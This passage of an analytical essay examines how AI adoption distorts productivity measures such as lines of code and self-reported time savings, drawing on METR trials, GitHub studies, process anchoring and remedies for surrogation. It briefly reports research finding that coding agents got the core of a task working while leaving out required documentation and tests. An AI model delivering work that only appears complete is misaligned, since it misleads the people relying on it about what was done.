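Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and other researchers at METR disagree with it. Kwa points out that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in about six months, when AI was already writing most of it, so wordier code probably explains little of that rise. This is a fair argument about length, but it doesn't show that the extra code was useful. Kwa also describes colleagues generating code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a map of a project's tasks.

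Outside the AI companies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

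| Count | Multiple of the level without AI | What it still measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | How much text somebody may have to maintain |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | How often people or agents save their work |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | How much work reviewers receive |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | How widely a developer's work is spread |
| Releases | 1.3 | How often users are offered a new version |

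The effect shrinks towards the end of the process, where people still have to review changes and decide what to release. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software. If it is 30% and the other steps take as long as before, writing code instantly would raise output by at most 43%. A count of merged changes is harder to inflate than a count of lines because a reviewer has to accept each change, but it depends on how strict the reviewer is and how finely developers divide their work.

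More releases do not necessarily mean more use either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them, and a larger share of apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

The study is observational, excludes software that companies write for internal use, and measures quality only by ratings and downloads. The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school and the Chicago AI Incubator funded it, and it relied partly on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells coding assistants. The finding that releases rise by 30% does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

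The pattern is similar for documents. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers are not necessarily worse off. For example, if 100 of 1,000 new books used to be good and 150 of 3,000 are now, the proportion has halved but there are 50 more good books. The number of titles still measures how much readers have to search through.

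### METR's trials with software developers

AI changes what output counts mean, so a fair test has to fix the work in advance and measure something other than output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in a METR trial from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in established projects they had worked on for about five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task and recorded how long it took. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, splitting one change into three or writing longer code could not make them look faster.

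Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

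Becker and colleagues found that when developers could use AI, their work took 19% longer, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. That is roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, so a company that counted lines would have concluded that AI made developers more productive. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, and the researchers could not establish whether AI had led developers to do more than the task required.

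The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large programs they knew very well, where an assistant helps least. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against generalising from the result.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. (The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, but it went from 19% slower to 18% faster.)

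METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks of this kind and eight that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no effect. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

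METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models. Participants each had eight working hours to make the same program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The program's running time is a good outcome metric here because producing more code does not improve it. But the pilot covers only one task, and it measures the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole.

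METR has also looked for the effect in a company's results. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, tentatively attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A doubling would still be a large gain, though far less than an eightfold one.

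Together, the later results make it likely that current tools speed up skilled developers, perhaps greatly. There is no good recent estimate of how much faster they work with AI than without it, partly because so few developers will now agree to work without it.

### Minutes saved, as employees report them

Many organisations ask employees how much time AI saves them instead of counting output. From October to December 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, a figure that ministers and newspapers repeated widely.

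The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences over the same months and was more cautious. Its staff also reported saving time, and most were satisfied with the tool. In a small set of observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. However, it had not set out to measure productivity and had collected little data on it, so the evaluation does not show that Copilot failed to improve productivity.

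The 26 minutes that civil servants reported saving is about 6% of their working day. When the developers in METR's study estimated AI's effect on work they had just done, they were off by about 40 percentage points. Civil servants may be better at judging how long office tasks such as emails take, but a self-reported saving of 6% with no measured comparison is still weak evidence that they saved any time.

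People also report more speed than value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, while the medians for three questions about the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two of the questions. The researchers could inspect the public work of two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

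### Costs that move to reviewers and colleagues

If drafting takes less time but checking does not, some of the time saved may become extra work for somebody else. Google Cloud's DORA programme measures how quickly teams deliver changes and how often those changes cause problems. Dubach (2026) reports in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that DORA's recent research associates AI adoption with faster delivery and greater instability.

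Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a team goes from 20 changes a month, of which 5% fail, to 30 changes, of which 10% fail. It now delivers 27 working changes instead of 19, but has three failures instead of one. The team gains four working changes for each extra failure, so it is better off only if those four changes do more good than the failure does harm. That may well be true for a company's internal website, but not for software that controls boilers.

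Data from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 Faros was tracking 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Growth rates can exaggerate a problem that starts small, since an incident rate that rises from 1% to 2% has doubled. Both organisations also have commercial interests, since Google offers AI coding tools and Faros benefits if managers think they need better monitoring.

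DORA regards lines of code and numbers of commits as "vanity metrics", and Conaway suggests instead measuring the cost per accepted change and how much code developers have to redo. The amount of redone code is the safer measure, because AI can lower the cost per accepted change by making each change smaller. Salesforce's "Agentic Work Units", which count work that AI agents complete, have a similar weakness, because a completed unit may also become cheaper to produce without becoming more useful.

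Outside software, the evidence comes mainly from surveys. In September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab published a survey of 1,150 American desk workers. About 40% said that in the past month they had received "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. These recipients estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. They were guessing both whether AI had produced the work and how much time it took them, and BetterUp has a commercial interest in workplace problems. But the mechanism is plausible, because a report written in 12 minutes only appears to save time if a colleague then needs two hours to find the mistakes.

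### Whether AI also makes quality cheaper to assess

One counterargument is that organisations counted output only because reading it took too long, and AI can read it for them. Suppose an agent with access to the repair records cuts the analyst's check from two hours to 12 minutes. The analyst can then draft and check 100 reports a week, and the company can assess every report directly instead of using the count as a stand-in for quality. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer and colleagues also expect better AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks.

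This is convincing where the checker can test the work against something the writer does not control. Software can run a program, recompute a total or compare a claim with the original record. But passing one such test is not always enough. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents in 2025 could often get the core of a task working while leaving out documentation and important tests that the project required.

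A more capable AI grader is a less convincing solution when it reads only the finished text. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes an assistant that checked papers against a list of requirements at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could get past it by inventing justifications. Newer models would probably catch the clumsier inventions, but no grader can tell whether an author ran an experiment if it sees only a sentence claiming that they did.

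You and colleagues use a simple model to show why the distinction matters. Reviewers check a fraction *q* of papers thoroughly and judge the rest by appearances, and *r* is the variance of the errors in those quick judgements divided by the variance of the papers' true quality. The correlation between score and quality is then

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² × *r*)

Suppose *r* is 1 and reviewers can check every paper. If the number of papers then quadruples, the fraction checked falls to a quarter and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.80. (The square is appropriate when a score blends both kinds of judgement. If each paper gets only one kind, the square disappears and the correlation is 0.76.) An AI that doubles the capacity for real checks raises the correlation to 0.89, or 0.82 without the square. An AI that imitates reviewers' scores only produces quick judgements faster and leaves *q* unchanged.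 In the model, authors may also stop putting effort into the truth of their claims while the scores still look reliable, because their effort depends on how likely a check is, not on how good past papers were.

An AI checker can also miss errors because it shares blind spots with the AI it checks, according to Catalini and colleagues. Suppose ten reports each contain a serious error and the checker is known to find 80% of errors. A manager would expect two to remain. But if five of the ten come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it finds none of those and four of the others, so six remain. The comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning reward models also supports caution about a checker's measured accuracy, since the models that were better at judging fixed cases usually lost their lead in training.

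AI output is also not yet reliable enough to make checking unimportant. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The test measured how well the models do work, not how well they grade it, so a model could fail and still be good at spotting other people's mistakes. An organisation can find out whether its AI grader misses mistakes by having people recheck a random sample of the work it has passed.

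## Following the process instead of the result

An organisation can also pursue the wrong thing without counting anything, if it judges AI work by the usual procedure instead of the result. *Process anchoring* is a convenient label for this, not an established term. Researchers study parts of it under names such as goal displacement and reengineering. It takes three forms:

- People treat having followed the procedure as success. The boiler company approves of a chatbot because it asks all twelve questions in the old telephone script.
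- Managers add AI to an unchanged workflow and judge it by the measures that workflow already had. The company speeds up one step of a ten-step approval and reports how fast that step has become.
- Managers make AI work fit a schedule that suits other kinds of engineering. The company's data scientists have to deliver something every two weeks, although nobody knows yet whether the repair records are good enough to use.

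### Rules that become ends in themselves

In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton explained how competent people come to put procedure ahead of results. A large organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it rewards rule-following with secure careers and pensions. Merton thought it also instils more devotion to the rules than the work needs, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials then start to value the rules for their own sake. When an unforeseen case comes up, they apply the rules anyway, even though doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this *displacement of goals*, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

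Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials held that he did not qualify because he had been in Antarctica, although he had gone there on an American expedition, in a ship flying the American flag. The officials had a better reason than Merton gives them credit for, because counting the expedition's base as American soil would have meant ruling on an international question over which they had no authority. An organisation can't expect junior staff to ignore a rule whenever it seems pointless, so it needs somebody with the power to make exceptions.

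Goal displacement resembles surrogation, except that people mistake a rule, rather than a number, for the goal. The harm also tends to be different. Someone who mistakes a count for the goal can keep pushing the count up, but a chatbot that already asks all twelve questions can't follow the procedure any further. An organisation anchored to a procedure mostly keeps doing the same thing while conditions change. This does little harm at first, so it is easy to overlook.

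Jeff Bezos warned in his 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders that in large organisations "the process can become the thing", and that people then stop looking at outcomes. He wrote that inexperienced leaders defend a bad outcome by saying the team followed the process, while more experienced ones investigate the process and improve it. He also wrote that a good process helps a company serve its customers. His advice comes from experience, and the letter gives no cases or figures to support it. Amazon had a token leaderboard within ten years, which suggests that the advice is hard to follow.

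Organisations that adopt AI risk following the process instead of the result whenever a person has to approve what the software decides. An auditor can easily confirm that somebody approved each decision, but it is harder to tell whether the approval made any difference. At the hospital that chose patients by predicted cost, an auditor checking the paperwork would have found nothing wrong with the doctors' review, even though the review hardly corrected the scores.

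### Putting AI into an unchanged workflow

Companies used computers to speed up old procedures long before they had AI. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, blamed this habit for the disappointing returns on information technology. His main example is Ford's North American accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people. For each delivery, clerks compared the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice, and they spent most of their time on cases where these did not match. Ford planned to cut the staff by about 20%, partly by installing better computers. Then its managers looked at Mazda, which did the same job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department seemed five times too large.

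Ford therefore asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. The clerk at the receiving dock now checked each delivery against a database of orders, and a computer prepared the payment. Without invoices there were far fewer mismatches, whereas better computers would only have helped the clerks sort them out faster. Where Ford introduced the new procedure, it cut the department's staff by 75%.

That figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the receiving clerks took over some of the checking. Hammer also ran a consultancy, and according to strategy+business, the consultants who promoted reengineering had compiled a bank of such anecdotes and saw them as the foundation of a new practice. A collection of successes can't show how often redesign fails, and Hammer himself called it "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result".

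A better example than Ford is the article's insurance company, which estimated that an application spent 22 days in process but that people worked on it for only 17 minutes. Assuming eight-hour days, the work took up less than 0.2% of the time. Customers would not have noticed if software had done all of it instantly.

### One faster step in a ten-step approval

Suppose the boiler company needs ten approvals before it replaces a boiler under warranty. At each step the file waits seven working hours in somebody's queue and then takes an hour of work, so the customer waits 80 working hours, or two weeks. The company buys an AI tool that does one of the ten steps, checking the engineer's report, in six minutes instead of an hour.

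| Change | Working hours until approval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0% |
| AI does the work of one step ten times as fast | 79.1 | 1% |
| The same, and the queue at that step disappears | 72.1 | 10% |
| AI does the work of all ten steps ten times as fast, but the queues remain | 71 | 11% |
| The company drops six unnecessary steps and uses no AI | 32 | 60% |
| One employee uses AI to do the other four steps in one sitting | 7.4 | 91% |

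The company already measures this step by reports checked per hour. That number rises tenfold, but the customer with no heating gets a new boiler only 54 minutes sooner.

If the work in one step takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time becomes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of what it was. Here *f* is 1/80, so even an instant check would save only 1.25%. The saving is larger if the queue existed because the person doing that step was overloaded, since faster work then clears the queue. However, the files may then pile up at the next desk.

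The last two rows assume that six steps are unnecessary and that one person can safely do the remaining four. If two of those four exist so that nobody can approve their own request, merging them removes a protection against fraud.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason why the order of the steps matters. In its economic model, a person must check every AI step that stands alone, but only the last of several consecutive AI steps. For example, say a process has four AI steps that take no time, each check takes 20 minutes, and the AI starts again after a failure. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the four are adjacent, checking takes about 25 minutes (20 divided by 0.95 to the fourth power). If human steps separate them, each needs its own check, and the total is about 84 minutes. At a 50% success rate, checking would take 320 minutes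 for the adjacent steps and 160 for the separate ones. Better AI may therefore bring little benefit until it is reliable enough for longer chains, and a large benefit soon afterwards.

In the model, checking a finished report is equally easy whether AI did the underlying analysis or only wrote it up. This assumption seems optimistic, because a mistake from three steps earlier may not be visible in the report. The researchers also compared real workflows. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people gave AI a smaller share of the steps when the suitable ones were scattered. This fits the model, but it is evidence about where people use AI, not about whether redesigning the work is worthwhile.

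### Factories that replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts

Economists often compare slow gains from new technology with the electrification of factories. Paul David made the comparison famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he tried to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned a central steel shaft along the length of the building. Electric motors were driving factory machinery by about 1883, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive in factories, a figure that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes from David's work.

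*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that many factories that did install electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting, with each section driving a group of machines. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department without stopping the rest. American manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

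*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electricity saved factories energy, but that the increase in output from the same labour and capital mattered more. A factory owner who judged an electric motor only by the fuel bill, as one would judge a steam engine, would have seen only the smaller benefit.

But the owners who kept their shafts were not necessarily anchored to the old process. David and Wright say the delay occurred largely because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. The price of electricity fell substantially only after 1914, and investment conditions were unusually good in the 1920s. They also attribute part of the productivity surge to changes in the labour market, after mass immigration from Europe ended and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices. An unchanged workflow therefore does not by itself show process anchoring. An owner who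 compared the cost of a new building with the likely gain and decided to wait was judging by results. The mistake is to keep the workflow without making that comparison, or to keep it after the costs have changed.

### Evidence on redesigning work around AI

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of adding AI to existing work, in which a randomly chosen half of 7,137 employees at 66 large firms received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Regular use cut the time employees spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, and there was some evidence that they also finished documents faster. They used Copilot most often in video meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change. Employees made the changes they could make alone, but not those that would have required agreement with colleagues.

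An average of no change can hide opposite changes at individual firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found as many firms with significant decreases in meeting time as with significant increases. If AI makes meetings more useful, some teams will hold fewer and others will move more work into them, so a company could not tell from meeting hours alone whether the tool had helped.

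Dillon and colleagues did not set out to test redesign. Firms could buy at most 300 licences each, and the typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot, so few teams could have reorganised around it. The trial also used an early version of the tool and had no clear measure of productivity. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised experiment with 515 start-ups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). All the firms received access to leading models, credits to pay for their use, and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). This support resembles what a company gets in an ordinary software purchase. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general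 workshops on entrepreneurship. The firms that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high as the other firms'.

Because both groups had the same tools, access to AI cannot explain the difference. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and an average can nearly double while most firms gain nothing. Suppose nine firms in each group of ten earn $1,000, and the tenth earns $11,000 in one group and $29,000 in the other. Average revenue is then 1.9 times as high in the second group, although nine of its ten firms are no better off. The programme lasted only ten weeks. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reorganising and how much from finding more uses for AI. Start-ups have few old procedures to give up, so it is unknown whether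 a 50-year-old insurer would gain as much from the same case studies.

Sometimes the existing workflow is better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which AI made the best customer-service staff respond more slowly, and more of their customers immediately contacted support again. The researchers suggest that the tool may have fitted badly with how they already worked. If so, a manager who made everybody use it would harm the service by disrupting a routine that worked better for these staff.

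Consultancies make stronger claims on weaker evidence. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* says that speeding up existing cycles "won't make a meaningful difference", and cites Sonar, a software company where three "frontrunner" teams built agents into every stage of their work. These teams completed 2.2 times as many pull requests. However, McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, the teams were not randomly selected, and AI has made pull requests easy to produce. The result is a correlation, although the effect is in the same direction as in the start-up experiment.

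Companies that add AI without changing how they work probably miss some of the gains it could bring. We don't have a good estimate of how large those gains are in an ordinary company, because no study here compares established companies that have the same AI tools but differ in whether they redesigned their workflows.

### Two-week sprints and data exploration

Agile methods divide software development into short cycles called sprints, often of two weeks, each of which should end with something that the customer can try. CodeConductor's *AI Development and Agile Practices Clash, Study Finds* quotes RAND's finding that 10 of the 50 industry interviewees believed that "rigid interpretations of agile processes are a poor fit for AI projects". Their complaint was about rigid use of agile, and RAND does not include agile among its five root causes of failure. ITPro, however, described these 10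 as "a large number of interviewees" and named agile development among the reasons why AI projects fail.

A team can estimate how long a login page will take to build because it has built others, but it cannot know how accurate a model will be before it has examined the data. Suppose the boiler company's data scientists want to predict faults. They try one approach per sprint, and each has a 30% chance of producing a usable model. On average they will need a little over three sprints, but there is a 49% chance that they will have no usable model after two and a 24% chance that they will have none after four. Better planning would not reduce this uncertainty, because it depends on what the repair records contain.

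If every sprint has to end with a finished product, the team can keep to the schedule by training a poor model on records it does not understand, or by splitting the work into tasks it is sure to finish, such as cleaning 2,000 rows. Neither approach establishes whether the records can predict faults.

Other studies have found the same problem. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that experimental tasks often overran their sprints and that strict time limits on preparing data disrupted the work. *Analysis of Software Engineering for Agile Machine Learning Projects* (2019) compared the records of a machine-learning team and another software team. The machine-learning team mentioned delays and unplanned tasks more often in its reviews of what had gone wrong. The researchers caution that the teams may also have differed in how they planned and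 how carefully they kept records, and two teams are too few to rule that out.

Practitioners also report benefits that a company would lose if it abandoned agile methods. In *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), three interviewees at the Dutch bank ING said that a feasibility study does not fit into small iterations, but two of them still valued agile work because it kept the team focused on practical goals or kept stakeholders informed. LeadDev's *Is agile manifesting or preventing AI adoption?* (2024) describes a data science team at the newspaper publisher News UK that was missing deadlines and working on too many things. Agile methods needed adapting, but they eventually helped the team find out what the business wanted. Regular meetings with the people who want the result also protect against the misunderstandings that RAND's interviewees described.

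ING handles this by putting a feasibility study before the sprints. Another option is to keep the two-week meeting but change what the team has to deliver. At the end of two weeks, the boiler company's data scientists would report what they had learned about the records, and the head of service would decide whether to pay for another two. That limits the money at risk when nobody knows how long the answer will take.

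AI coding tools have changed the problem since RAND's interviews in 2023. An agent can build a feature in an afternoon, so two weeks may now be too long to wait before showing it to a customer. Microsoft's *Agile development*, a guide for software engineers, recommends frequent, light planning over rigid, fixed-length cycles for teams that use AI tools. Agents can also try many models in a day, so some feasibility studies that used to overrun a sprint probably now fit into one. But agents can't speed up tests that depend on real-world conditions. If the company wants to know whether its fault predictions hold up in cold weather, it has to wait for winter.

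The evidence for dropping sprints is weak. Atlassian's *Writing tickets for AI agents* describes a team that skipped the usual sprint meetings, worked with agents, and produced about five times as much per engineer as a traditional project of similar size. Atlassian measured output by lines of code, program complexity and similar quantities, which are poor measures of the product's quality. The team changed its tools and its process at the same time, so nobody can tell how much skipping the meetings contributed. Atlassian also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Jira, the software in which the team wrote nearly five times as many tickets per person.

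### When judging by procedure is right

The inexperienced leader Bezos describes, who defends a bad outcome by pointing to the process, is sometimes right. Results can be a poor guide to the quality of the work when luck plays a large part, when they take years to arrive, or when a bad result would be a disaster.

Suppose one surgical team follows a safety checklist and has complications in 1% of operations, while another skips it and has them in 2%. After 100 operations each, there is about a 39% chance that the team skipping the checklist has had no more complications than the other. A hospital would need roughly 2,300 operations by each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, but it can find out in an afternoon whether the teams use the checklist.

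Auditors check procedures because successful fraud is hidden. A year in which nobody found fraud is weak evidence that none took place, so an auditor checks whether the person who orders goods can also approve the payment. Safety reviewers can't wait for results, because that would mean waiting for an accident. A company that launches a dangerous system without a review and suffers no harm may only have been lucky.

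Procedures also protect people. Merton noted that shared rules protect subordinates from a superior's arbitrary decisions. Rules protect customers in the same way. If a company rejects one customer's warranty claim but waives the rules for a neighbour, the first customer has a fair complaint, however good the company's results are on average.

Bezos allows for some of this. He wrote that reversible decisions need only a light process, which implies that irreversible decisions may need a heavier one.

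These arguments depend on a known link between the procedure and the result, and AI can break that link while everybody still follows the procedure. Suppose a hospital has two radiologists read every scan, and each misses 10% of tumours. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of tumours will be missed by both. The hospital then replaces both radiologists with copies of the same model, which also misses 10%. If both copies make the same mistakes, the hospital misses 10% of tumours, ten times as many as before, and its records still show two readings of every scan.

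### A test for a misplaced anchor

An anchor is misplaced if an organisation insists on a procedure even though it could judge the result directly, safely and in time to act on it. It is also misplaced if the procedure no longer prevents the failure it was introduced to prevent.

To apply this, somebody has to name the failure each step prevents, and often nobody can. Hammer describes an insurance company whose regional offices regularly sent reports to the home office, where staff filed but never used them. If a step does have a purpose, the organisation can drop it for a random sample of low-risk cases and compare the results. Hammer suggests asking what would happen if a manager reviewed only purchases above $500. A company could try that for a month at little risk.

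Where failures are rare or severe, such a trial would be too slow or too dangerous. The organisation can instead plant known errors and count how many the step catches. The hospital with two copies of one model would soon find that the second reading caught almost nothing the first had missed.

One of the twelve questions in the boiler company's telephone script asks for the boiler's serial number. The chatbot already has it from the customer's account, so the company can drop the question for half of its customers and check whether fewer boilers get mended. Another question asks whether the customer can smell gas. Perhaps one customer in 10,000 says yes, and the company should not experiment with leaving that question out for real customers. It can test the chatbot with invented customers who mention a smell of gas in passing, and check whether the chatbot tells them to leave the house.

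## Ways to reduce metric distortion and the evidence for them

Testing which of the twelve questions still matter would improve the boiler company's script, but the support team's bonus would still reward the wrong count. An unclear objective, a measure that people mistake for the goal and a target that people game each need a different remedy. Researchers have tested a few of these remedies in laboratories, but others rest on the advice of experienced people, which may be good but is weaker evidence.

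### Agreeing on the purpose before the work starts

To address unclear objectives, RAND recommends making sure that technical staff understand a project's purpose and its field, and committing each team to "solving a specific problem for at least a year". A year gives staff time to learn details that a brief would leave out. An engineer working on boiler faults, for example, might learn that some customers say "fixed" when they have only reset the boiler. The commitment also discourages leaders from changing priorities halfway, which RAND's interviewees complained about, and a leader who is unwilling to make it may not care much about solving the problem.

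This advice comes from the same interviews as the list of causes, and RAND's researchers did not test whether teams that follow it fail less often. At Weave, the fashion company, developers worked on the scheduling tool for more than two years and still failed, because nobody decided what a good schedule was. A year is also a long time to spend on a mistake now that a small team can build something in weeks. The advice is best read as committing to the problem for a year, but not to the first solution.

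RAND's advice to universities does less to address the failure it found there. Its two main recommendations are to get data through partnerships with government and to expand doctoral programmes for practitioners. Academics would still be judged on publications under both, although *AI Apocalypse* adds that universities could also count practical applications as success.

*Asking the Right Questions* (2026), published by INFORMS, a professional society for analysts, recommends writing a problem statement before extracting data. In one example, executives at a large retailer wanted "personalisation" but had conflicting definitions of it. The team could not run controlled tests because nobody had defined success, and staff went back to doing the work by hand. INFORMS argues that three independent studies agree on why such projects fail, but one of them is RAND's and all three rely on practitioners'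 reports. INFORMS is also promoting its own framework for analytics projects.

Managers can all sign a written statement of the goal and still disagree about it if the wording is vague enough. One way to check is to ask each manager to choose between two specific results. Suppose one chatbot would get 7,000 boilers working a month for £100,000, and another would get 7,500 working for £140,000. The extra 500 boilers cost £80 each. If the finance director picks the first and the head of service picks the second, they have not agreed on a goal.

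### Choosing the strategy and explaining decisions

A remedy for surrogation needs to keep the difference between the metric and the goal in view. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who took part in choosing the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy is a large part of choosing it, but to their surprise, the researchers did not find that deliberation alone reduced surrogation.

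At the boiler company, then, a workshop about a strategy the board has already chosen would probably not help. Letting the support team decide whether to prioritise quick or lasting repairs might help, but the board would have to accept the team's choice. A company with 5,000 employees also cannot let each of them choose.

Other experiments have reduced surrogation without giving anybody a choice of strategy, so "necessary" is too strong when Choi and colleagues conclude that taking part in that choice appears to be "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for reducing it. In one such experiment, reported in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019), experienced chess players bet on unfinished games. There are two common ways to judge who is winning. Material count adds up the pieces left on the board, and is easy but crude. An engine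 score, which a chess program calculates, also takes account of where the pieces stand.

In the experiment described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, players studied ten boards in each of three phases, betting first for themselves, then on behalf of a boss, then for themselves again. The boss divided a bonus among four players after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results. Everybody wrote a few sentences to explain each bet, and the two groups differed only in whether the boss would read them.

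Bentley measured distortion by comparing bets on games with similar engine scores but different material counts. In one game, the leading side had an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4. In another, the engine score was 4.36 but the material count was 0, so the whole advantage lay in the position of the pieces. A good player should bet about the same on both, but a large bet on the second looks foolish to a boss who sees only the material count. Bentley calculated bias as the average bet on games like the first minus the average bet on games like the second. A hypothetical player who bets 80 on the first kind and 50 on the second has a bias of 30.

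This bias grew during the second phase among players whose boss could not read their explanations. It was still above its original level in the third phase, when they were betting their own money again and no longer had a boss to impress. Players whose boss could read the explanations bet much as they had before. Both groups wrote explanations, so the difference came from knowing that the boss, who controlled their bonus, would read them.

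The explanations helped even though the boss could not check them, which is encouraging. But these players wrote their own, whereas an employee can now ask an AI assistant for a persuasive account of a poor week, and a manager who suspects this may stop reading. If 40 employees each spend ten minutes a week on an explanation and their manager reads each one for three minutes, the company spends nearly nine hours a week on them. Strategic Finance suggests that a company that cannot do this all year could still do it when it introduces a new measure.

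A third experiment, reported in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Chang and Cheng, 2023), found that letting managers change their measures reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. The researchers explain in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* that asking managers whether a measure is still suitable reminds them that the measure is not the strategy. Managers may choose measures on which they already look good, so someone whose pay does not depend on the result should approve the changes.

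All these experiments are evidence of an effect in people making unfamiliar decisions for small sums, but they do not show how large it would be in a support team that has used the same dashboard for two years.

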